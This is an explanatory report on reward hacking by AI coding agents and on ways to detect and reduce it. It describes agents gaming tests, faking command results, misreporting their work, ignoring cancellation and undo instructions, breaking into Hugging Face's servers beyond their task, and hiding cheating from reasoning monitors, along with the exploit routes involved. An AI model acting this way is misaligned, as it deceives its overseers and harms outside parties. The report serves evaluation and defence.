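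They start with two copies of the same model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The documents never show a model acting on either preference, so the copies have no example to imitate. Both copies then attempt the same task.

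Teaching a model the grader's preference through training takes more work than stating it in the prompt, but a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test. The conflict between grader and leadership also matters, because in early trials without it, a model that learned what one authority wanted tended to assume that the others wanted the same, so nobody could tell whom it was trying to please.

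The measure is the difference between the two copies. For some behaviour f,

gap = R(grader wants f, developer does not) − R(developer wants f, grader does not),

where R is the share of runs in which the copy does f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during an RL run that included no safety training. In one task, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the job.

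| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise more often in the first column, where OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, whereas a model loyal to its developer would have done so less often. The late version's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, compared with about twice as high for the early version. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

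The 9% is better evidence of motive than the 87%. Before reading any of the documents, the late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time, so by default it behaved as if finishing was what counted. Once it believed that honesty would score well, it nearly always kept the promise, so it was able to do so. Carelessness would not explain such a large change.

A further experiment bears more directly on the hotel's problem. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had used RL to train versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that cheated by editing test files. Højmark and colleagues gave them documents about which of two equivalent ways of building a list in Python the grader preferred, a harmless matter of style. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The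 documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had learned something broader than a trick with test files, though how much broader depended heavily on the model.

These results have limits. The o3 figures come from a single training run, and the versions tested were not the one OpenAI released. The tasks were mostly short. When the researchers tracked the change during training using matters of style, reward-seeking rose clearly on two of their four main sets of coding tasks, and the evidence on the other two was mixed. The method also depends on the model absorbing the false belief, so a gap of zero could mean either that the model is honest or that the documents failed to instill the belief.

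Released models have shown signs of similar tendencies during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. A model can be aware of a grader without tailoring its answers to it, but there is stronger evidence that Claude Fable 5 did this. When Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

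### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to pass a test damaged another company. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, left each other messages in a shared internal system, and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, taking some private data and many credentials. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network, where a security alert on 19 July finally led staff to investigate.

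Most of the trouble came from tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. This fits the general pattern that agents cheat most on hard tasks, but these agents also had the skill and time to keep trying for days.

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

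The investigators found that the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its hidden strings. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they got each string. They spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, although OpenAI's version had no such check and would have accepted it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says the search for ready-made solutions was also a primary reason for the attack.

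METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. In one passage of reasoning that OpenAI published, an agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal of finding a solution.

At least 20% of agents also showed clear interest in ways to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results. The investigators noticed only small trials, but could have missed better fakes. When agents gave a reason for the tampering, it was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst examples was a malicious code contribution with a misleading description.

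The incident is strong evidence that gaming a check can lead to serious misconduct when agents are capable, persistent and stuck. These agents had much the same aim as one that special-cases a test, but they did much more harm because they could do more and keep trying for longer.

Reward-seeking does not fully explain the agents' behavior. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments so that others could learn about the scorer, and METR attributes part of the participation to a general inclination to help other agents.

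It is also unclear how far the incident applies to commercial products. The main model involved was for internal research only and ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public systems. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training had reinforced it. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

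### How agents take up cheating from each other

Agents at OpenAI drew each other into the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined.

Vaid tested in controlled experiments whether agents copy their teammates' cheating. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those whose teammates had submitted honest work.

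Those two figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Agents seem to have treated the acceptance of a teammate's cheat as permission to copy it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. But a teammate's cheat also showed them a method that worked, which may be why rejecting it offered limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats cheated anyway.

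The influence carried over to a new problem within one conversation, but when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference largely disappeared (39% compared with 32%). In the networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% on the first problem when nobody posted warnings, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. The same model can therefore be almost always honest or almost always dishonest depending on what it has just seen, which counts against treating one cheat as a sign of its lasting character.

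*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the three agents it studied in each team. The test was weak because the agents posted messages for each other in only 9 of the 140 teams with a cheating peer. Even so, some agents justified their cheating by calling it "the team norm".

### Other explanations for a gamed test

Many of the most worrying results come from models that researchers made specifically for their experiments. Dubiński and colleagues trained theirs on harmful examples, and Redwood Research rewarded its models for passing tests by any means. These experiments show that cheating can lead to worse conduct, but not how often that happens in a product that has been through safety training. In the real coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents often disobeyed instructions and misreported their work, but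 they very rarely did damage that was hard to reverse.

Released models also game checks for different reasons, some more worrying than others. In one experiment, researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to speed up a web dashboard without changing how it looked. The model knew that the automatic test for speed and appearance was switched off. In one run, it made the dashboard faster by spoiling its appearance, noted in its reasoning that nothing would catch this, and marked the work as ready. When the researchers replayed the run from just before that decision with a notice that the test was back on, the model stopped cheating. A notice that the test was still off made little difference. The model was therefore responding to the chance of being caught rather than following a blind habit. However, it cheated this way in only 2 of 77 runs.

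In another run of the same task, a fault made the speed measurements unreliable. The model estimated that its code would be fast enough on a less busy machine and marked the work as ready. It was not discouraged by the test being switched back on, because it reasoned that it could try again if the test failed. This looks more like wishful thinking than deceit. In both runs, the user would have received unfinished work labelled as ready and could not have told from the label which kind of run had produced it.

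Misunderstood instructions may also explain some of the behaviour, but not all of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept working on the dashboard after a notice that the job was cancelled and no further work was needed. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code sometimes kept changes despite clear instructions to undo them. These models seem to have a drive to finish tasks that goes beyond what the user wants.

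The behaviour of gpt-oss-120b was closer to deliberate deception. In a number-guessing game, it often broke explicit rules by reading the answer from a file. When the researchers asked it to summarise its method and told it the summary would count towards its grade, it described an honest search in 46 of the 50 runs in which it had cheated.

In similar experiments comparing many models, those that cheated more often on agent tasks were also more likely to make up a plausible answer when asked about a software tool that does not exist. This suggests that gaming a check predicts at least one other fault, bluffing. The link does not prove that one causes the other, because a developer that pays little attention to honesty could produce both.

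A gamed test should worry the hotel's engineers less if otherwise trustworthy models often game tests too. Suppose that one model in 100 is broadly untrustworthy and games a hard test half the time, while the rest do so 5% of the time. A gamed test then raises the chance that the hotel has an untrustworthy model from 1% to about 9%. If the other models gamed hard tests 25% of the time, that chance would rise to only about 2%.

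The engineers can learn more from how the agent cheated. If they told it only to get the tests passing, and it disclosed the special case in a comment, a narrow habit is a reasonable explanation. They should be more concerned if their instructions forbade special-casing, if the agent reported the bug as fixed, or if it searched other systems for the answer. An agent that searches other systems should not have access to guests' payments, even if it is only trying to pass the test, because that aim alone led OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face.

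## What reduces reward hacking and what only hides it

A company that uses an agent can tell it not to cheat, close the loopholes it might exploit and monitor its work. The developer can also penalise cheating during training. Each of these can reduce reward hacking, but penalties in particular can also teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. So a fall in detected cheating is good news only if detection hasn't got worse.

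### Telling the agent not to cheat

Tests from 2025 gave conflicting results on how well this works. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published that June, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a program for training language models. With no added instruction, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of its 20 runs. When METR tried four additions to the prompt, including requests to use the intended method and not to cheat, the rate ranged from 70% to 95%. With only 20 runs per prompt, chance could easily produce differences of that size.

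Misunderstanding doesn't explain these results well. After o3 planned to cheat on a different task, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

Another 2025 study, which Kouremetis cites, found a much larger effect. On the coding benchmark ImpossibleBench, stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as low as 1%.

Kouremetis's July 2026 experiment, the source of the 37.1% figure for cheated passes in runs without a warning, also tested two warnings against cheating. Each of the 22 models attempted the same 23 cybersecurity tasks three times, once with no warning and once with each warning, for 1,518 audited runs in all. The milder warning told agents to exploit the real flaw and not to look for the answer online or in the task's own files. The stricter one listed the banned actions, said the evaluation was monitored, and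 threatened automatic failure for cheating even if the answer was correct.

| Instruction | Runs in which the agent tried to cheat | Passes involving cheating | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 | 132 |
| Milder warning | 18.6% | 30 | 174 |
| Stricter warning | 8.5% | 11 | 174 |

The middle row covers 21 models, because Grok 4.20 mostly gave up without trying under the milder warning.

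The effect of the warnings varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of tasks without a warning, 8.7% with the milder warning and none with the stricter one. Grok 4.20's rate fell only from 52.2% to 43.5% with the stricter warning, and Qwen3 Coder Next's stayed at 17.4% in all three conditions. A buyer can't assume that wording that works on one model will work on another.

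An online summary of the experiment by Kouremetis reports that the warnings increased cheating in four models. The evidence for this is weak because each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and the Kouremetis paper estimates that a model's results can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on 7 tasks without a warning and 16 with the milder one. But it didn't cheat at all under the stricter warning, which would be odd if warnings made it cheat more. The paper treats all these increases as indistinguishable from noise.

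The kind of cheating also changed. Under the stricter warning, the number of runs in which agents searched the web for answers fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which they looked in the testing system itself rose from 15 to 20. A rise of five could be chance, though seven models did this only after being warned. In seven runs under the stricter warning, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

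The stricter warning also gave agents reason to believe that cheating would score badly. A reward-seeking agent would obey it as long as it believed the threat, so the 8.5% cheating rate may be too low an estimate for work that nobody seems to be checking. But the threat can't fully explain the drop, because the milder warning contained no threat and still cut cheating by nearly half.

Specific wording probably helps too, because a list of banned actions leaves the model less room to decide what counts as cheating than a general request not to cheat. The hotel's engineers could tell their agent not to edit the tests, not to write code for particular test dates, and to report a bug as unfixed if it gets stuck. Adding these instructions takes almost no effort, and Kouremetis found no sign that warnings reduced honest success overall.

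Instructions work less well when training rewards the model for ignoring them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes RL runs in which four small models could pass coding tasks by cheating. Prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it, and the models often disguised it in their reasoning. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could still identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

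### Closing the loopholes

A technical restriction, unlike an instruction, works even if the agent doesn't choose to comply. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training software agents, separates two problems that need different restrictions: interfering with the tests and finding the published solution.

An operator can stop an agent from interfering with the tests by running them in an environment the agent has never accessed. In that paper's method, the system takes only the agent's changes to the source code, applies them to a fresh copy of the project, and runs tests that the evaluator controls. The agent's other changes, such as edits to a test file or an installed package, don't affect the result.

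Making the visible test files read-only is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Kouremetis cites researchers at UC Berkeley whose agent scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, without changing the individual tests. The agent added a small piece of code that the testing software loads automatically, and this code marked every test as passed.

Models can find published solutions in more places than a developer might expect. During work on *Maco-RL* (2026), a training method for agents, models found fixes in a project's history, copied a missing function from a folder of previously built code, and recovered another from a second copy of the source code. The researchers removed all of these sources, but they had to know about each one first. Removing material can also break a project. *One to More, More to One* keeps the labels on old versions because some projects need them to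 determine their version number.

A company working on private software has less to fear from published solutions, so it should focus on tests and permissions. In the sessions that Transluce studied, one agent switched off a project's review requirement, which it couldn't have done if its account hadn't been allowed to change that setting. A company can also block access to live databases and payment systems, which an agent rarely needs to fix a bug.

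These measures can have a large effect. Kouremetis cites Thaman's finding that a hardened environment cut exploits by 87.7%.

Network access is harder to restrict because agents often need it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen team trained a coding agent after removing later versions of the code and the project's link to GitHub. As the agent became more capable, it learned to restore the link, download a new copy of the project, or fetch the fix with other commands. The team decided against cutting off the network entirely because agents had to install packages and read documentation.

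The team blocked any command that combined a repository address with a network access tool, and told the agent why. With this blocker, the agent's benchmark performance kept improving during training, and the average length of its runs grew from 50 to 130 turns. The team inspected runs by hand and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the cheating.

The report gives no cheating rate from before or after the rule was added, so this is weaker evidence than measured rates would be. The rule also looks for particular words, so an agent might evade it by installing a newer release of the same software, which already contains the fix. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a stricter setup that restricts access to other package versions too. Xiaomi also runs a "hack agent" to look for remaining loopholes, closes any the agent finds, and runs it again. A deployer could do the same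 before giving an agent a new job.

Blocking cheats during training may have a lasting benefit. Throughout training, the environment for *SWE-Master* (2026), another coding agent, blocked attempts to retrieve fixes and returned a warning. When the researchers lifted the block, the agent's performance fell slightly. They think the block had kept it from learning to use these shortcuts well, so its attempts to cheat worked less often than ordinary problem-solving. The agent was still inclined to cheat, however.

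Data from the Qwen team suggests that blocking ways to cheat makes cheating less useful but doesn't stop agents from trying. *The Verification Horizon* examined training runs in an environment from which the team had already removed the obvious leaks. Agents still searched the project's history in 21.1% of runs, which passed 56.6% of the time, and tampered with the testing software in 8.3%, which passed 41.5% of the time. The overall pass rate was 60.0%. Only 4.3% of runs retrieved a ready-made solution, but these passed 72.3% of the time. The low pass rate for runs with tampering doesn't prove that the team's changes made tampering useless, because agents may tamper mainly on tasks they are already failing.

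Agents that keep trying to cheat are a risk if they later work in a less secure environment. The searches in *Coding or Cheating?* would have been a risk outside their sealed environment.

### Why a locked test can still be gamed

File permissions can't stop the hotel's agent from special-casing the leap-year test, because its job is to edit the booking program. The only remedy is to add a check that special-cased code would not pass.

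*The Verification Horizon* explains why such checks are hard to build. A good check must be practical to run constantly, reflect what the user wants, and resist exploitation by models. Most checks meet only two of these requirements. Automated tests can run constantly and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A language model used as a grader can also run constantly and can judge more of the work, but stronger models learn to exploit it. Expert reviewers are good at judging what the user wants and are hard to fool, but they can't review everything.

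When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages with a grader that looked at screenshots and source code, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team replaced that grader with one that clicked through each page in a browser and scored what happened. Writing more code then stopped raising scores, and the models did better on test tasks.

In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, an agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into its actions. The code overwhelmed the language model that graded the actions and led it to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the actions fixed the problem.

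Some checks need repair even if no agent is exploiting them. The Qwen team found training tasks whose tests had little to do with the instructions, including some that required the original programmer's spelling mistakes. An agent could hardly pass such tests without cheating. After the team used a language model to filter out tasks with faulty tests or unclear instructions, RL produced better results on two of three software benchmarks and similar results on the third.

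*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed check can stay effective as models improve, and calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence" of training towards an imperfect goal. The theorem it cites, by Skalse and colleagues, proves less than this. The Qwen team's own experience is better support, because its agents found new loopholes as they became more capable. A company should therefore expect to revise its checks whenever it upgrades its agent.

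### Penalties in training

Developers can also lower a model's reward when they catch it cheating. The Qwen team used a monitor that read the full record of each training attempt, including commands, network requests and edits, and penalised known ways of cheating. After each stretch of training, a language model searched recent attempts for new ways of cheating, and the team added the recurring ones to those the monitor penalised.

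| Average over three software benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent tried to cheat | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed by cheating | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed honestly | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have preferred the model that cheated more.

These are the best results for any measure in this section, but they have a serious weakness because the Qwen team used the same monitor to train the model and to count its cheating. If the model learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed, those passes appear as honest in the table. Running both models in a sealed environment would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

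Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that this risk comes from the incentives themselves. A simple version of the argument uses the hotel's bugs. Suppose a training attempt scores 1 for passing the tests, 0 for failing them, and −F if a monitor catches it cheating. Let h be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and d the chance that the monitor catches a cheat, and suppose that an uncaught cheat always passes. Cheating then earns more on average when

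(1 − d) − dF > h, which is the same as d < (1 − h)/(1 + F).

If the penalty for a detected cheat is 1 and the agent can honestly fix an easy bug 90% of the time, cheating has a lower expected reward than an honest attempt once the monitor catches more than 5% of cheats. For a hard bug that the agent can honestly fix 10% of the time, the monitor has to catch more than 45%. The same penalty therefore deters cheating least on hard tasks, where agents already cheat most.

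A larger penalty would help, but it also makes each false alarm more harmful. With a penalty of 9, catching just over 9% of cheats would be enough to deter cheating on the hard bug. But if the monitor also wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, those attempts would lose an average of 0.45 points to false alarms, far more than the 0.1 they gain by fixing the bug.

The bigger problem is that an agent can usually cheat in more than one way. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of cheats that return "2" for the exact dates in the hotel's test, but only 20% of those that disguise the special case as a general rule about late February. If the penalty is 1, then on the hard bug the obvious cheat earns an average reward of −0.2, honest work earns 0.1, and the disguised cheat earns 0.6. Training would discourage the obvious cheat and reinforce the disguised one. If the agent switched from one to the other,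 the monitor would raise two-thirds fewer alarms, but the hotel would have as many faulty fixes as before.

Penalising a model's written reasoning creates the same problem more directly. If a model loses reward for writing that it will special-case a test, it can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning the cheat. Not mentioning it lets the model keep the reward for passing the test, which it would lose by not cheating.

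Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first demonstrated this in March 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. METR cites their work as evidence that strong training pressure can lead a model to evade a monitor rather than stop reward hacking, though METR wanted to see more experiments.

Google later ran a version of the experiment by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't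 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought it had improved a great deal.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the change. But this is one small experiment, and even under the penalty the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

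Not grading the reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be honest. Baum argues that RL can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody grades it, because a model that talks itself into breaking a rule may then earn more reward. The small model that described its cheating as a way to prevent cheating may be an example.

METR suggests that when the monitor finds a cheat, the developer should repair the scoring program instead of punishing the model. The cheat then earns no reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. This is slower, since someone has to repair each loophole, and it doesn't work for faults that no test can detect. Inoculation prompting aims to stop cheating from leading to worse behaviour, but it doesn't stop the cheating itself.

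The Qwen team and Baum both expect a continuing contest between models and monitors, but they disagree about whether that is acceptable. The Qwen team treats updating the monitor as a normal part of training. Baum regards it as a "cat-and-mouse game" in which even one loss may be unacceptable if the models are dangerous enough. The Qwen team's approach is reasonable for the hotel's booking program, because engineers can correct a wrong bill if the monitor misses a cheat. Baum's objection is much stronger for an agent that could break into other companies' systems.

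### Monitoring agents at work

Most buyers can't retrain a commercial model, but they can monitor what it does. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor is typically another advanced model. It can block an action before it takes effect or flag finished work for a person to inspect.

Reading an agent's actions works well for catching cheating that leaves an obvious trace, such as downloading a fix, editing a test or changing a permission. It works less well for catching code that special-cases a test, because that looks like any other edit. METR notes that telling a clever optimisation from a fragile hack often takes specialist knowledge of the task.

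A model's reasoning can reveal the intention behind an ambiguous edit. In 2025, OpenAI ran METR's monitor on 2,752 past requests to o3 and gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the monitor had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking. The monitor was therefore reliable on the most suspicious cases, but 10 random cases are far too few to estimate how much it missed.

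Models' reasoning may also be becoming less useful for monitoring. AISI's July 2026 study of cheating found that models often cheated without mentioning it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

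Cheating is also harder to detect in long runs. Kouremetis found that a language model reading the records of agents' work did well on short ones but missed cheating in those with more than 100 messages, such as a search for the answer file at step 200. The average run had about 111 messages. To catch what the model missed, Kouremetis added a program that searched every record for suspicious commands, had the model look again wherever the two disagreed, and left the remaining cases to a person. The program costs little to run and checks long records as thoroughly as short ones, but it finds only the patterns someone has thought of.

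Monitoring takes computing time, because a second model has to read much of what the first one does, and a monitor that approves actions in advance also slows the agent down. False alarms are another drawback. Anthropic's approval monitor wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but at 56 actions per task, the average in Kouremetis's experiment, that rate would interrupt about one task in five if the errors were independent.

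Even so, a good monitor can save a lot of work. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and games 20 of them, and a monitor catches 80% of the gamed tasks and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. People then have to inspect only the 65 flagged tasks, 16 of which are gamed, and the other four gamed tasks get through.

But if the monitor catches only 40% of the gamed tasks, it will flag 57 tasks and miss 12 gamed ones. The number of alarms is almost the same in both cases, so a manager can't tell a good monitor from a poor one by counting alarms. Someone has to test the monitor on work known to contain cheating.

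Different methods of detecting reward hacking can find different cases. METR checked the same set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a monitor and by inspecting unusually high scores. The monitor found four cases and the inspection found three, but only two cases were the same. Of the five known cases, the monitor missed one and the inspection missed two, and there may be others that both missed.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Even well-resourced developers struggle with monitoring, and outside testers found several gaps in the system one leading laboratory used on its own agents.

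### The measures compared

A company that buys an agent controls the agent's instructions, its environment and most of the checks on its work, but depends on the developer for anything that happens in training.

| Measure | Who can apply it | Measured effect | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions not to cheat | Anyone who writes the agent's prompt | Runs with attempted cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models | Some models barely respond, and others may obey only while they expect a check |
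| Closing loopholes | Whoever runs the agent's environment | 87.7% fewer exploits on one benchmark | Agents look for new routes, and can still special-case tests in code they are allowed to edit |
| Better tests and graders | Whoever designs the check | Repairs closed particular exploits, with no overall figure | Stronger models may find new weaknesses |
| Penalising actions in training | The model's developer | Passes gained by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, by the training monitor's own count | Training can reinforce whatever cheating the monitor misses |
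| Penalising written reasoning | The model's developer | Hacking-related words fell 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose 26% | The model may cheat just as much and mention it less |
| Monitoring | The developer or the company using the agent | One monitor stopped 83% of 52 actions that overstepped the user's wishes, but was not built to catch gamed tests | An untested monitor may miss most of the cheating without anyone noticing |

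## How to test an agent on one's own tasks

A company can't just look up its agent's cheating rate, because the rate depends heavily on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) compares four models on three tests of reward hacking. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, on at most 2% in EvilGenie, and on 23% to 45% in the paper's own test. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate on the paper's test and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

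To estimate how often an agent cheats on the company's own work, the company has to choose tasks, define cheating, check its tests for loopholes, run the agent, classify the runs and compute an interval for the rate. The computing can be cheap. Roth and colleagues paid about $2,500 for 2,225 runs. Staff time for preparing tasks and checking results will probably cost more.

### Choosing the tasks

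Most of the tasks should be a random sample of recent work, so that the results estimate how often the agent will cheat in ordinary use. The hotel's engineers could draw theirs from the past year's bug reports and restore the version of the booking program from before each fix. They should also test the agent on a separate set of the hardest jobs they would consider delegating, to see what it does when it gets stuck. They should calculate the cheating rate separately for each set, because a combined rate would not accurately describe either one.

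The hard set matters because agents usually cheat more on harder tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found the opposite, but all its tasks were impossible to complete honestly. Difficulty could therefore affect how much work it took to cheat, but not whether an agent got stuck.

The agent should have the same instructions, tools and permissions in the test as at work, but it should run on a copy of the system without real guests' data. Small differences in setup can greatly change how often an agent cheats. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 stop and flag a faulty task for a person, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. If the hotel's agent can ask for help at work, it should be able to do so in the test.

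### Deciding what counts as cheating

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has published guidance on this problem. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what an evaluator wants to measure and how the task works. According to NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, a valid measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, so an unintended solution counts as cheating even if the model misunderstood the rules.

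The company still has to decide which borderline cases count as cheating before it sees results, because they can greatly change the rate. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents on difficult contest problems. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code wrote the expected answers into its program 2.1% of the time. Another 20.7% of the time, it submitted a crude rule that worked for many of the tests but did not solve the problem, such as always returning 0 for large inputs. Its cheating rate was therefore about 2% or 23%, depending on whether such rules count.

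Rules can also be too broad. CAISI used to forbid agents to look up "any additional information" about the software flaw they had to exploit, even though human researchers would often download the program's source code. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the replacement rule, which allows the source code but not published analyses of the flaw. Under another rule, an agent fails if it causes the required damage by other means. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms when a model reviewed the runs.

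For the hotel, a usable rule might be that the program must count the nights correctly for any pair of dates. The agent may read the tests but may not edit them or look for a later version of the code. The engineers should record failed attempts to cheat separately from successful ones, because an attempt that fails in the test might succeed in real use. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes on most of its benchmarks.

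### Auditing the tests for loopholes

A company's tests probably have more loopholes than it expects. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first maps how the scoring works and where the scoring relies on something a test-taker could change. It then searches for flaws, writes a program to exploit them, and runs the program to check its score. These programs got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks.

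BenchJack found 219 flaws in eight classes. Wang and colleagues turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The hotel's engineers could start with one question for each class.

| Class of flaw | Question about the hotel's tests |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scoring share an environment | Can the agent change any file or program that the scoring uses? |
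| The answer comes with the task | Can the agent reach the real fix, including online? |
| The scoring program runs the agent's code | Could that code take over the scoring program? |
| A model grades the work | Could a comment in the code persuade the grader to pass it? |
| The scoring looks for matching text | Would "2 nights" pass wherever it appeared? |
| The scoring logic has gaps | Would an empty or partial fix pass? |
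| The scoring trusts results the agent can alter | Could the agent fake the message that all tests passed? |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | Does it need the internet or administrator rights? |

The most common causes of near-total failure were the shared environment and trusting results that the agent can alter. Many of the other flaws affected only one task, and some could not have been exploited on their own.

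The engineers should repeat the audit after each repair. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. Only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced that share to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. Patching did little where the agent and the scoring ran in the same process, and those benchmarks needed a redesign.

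CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline and recommends removing any files that give away the solution. It had missed a configuration file in which agents found an answer.

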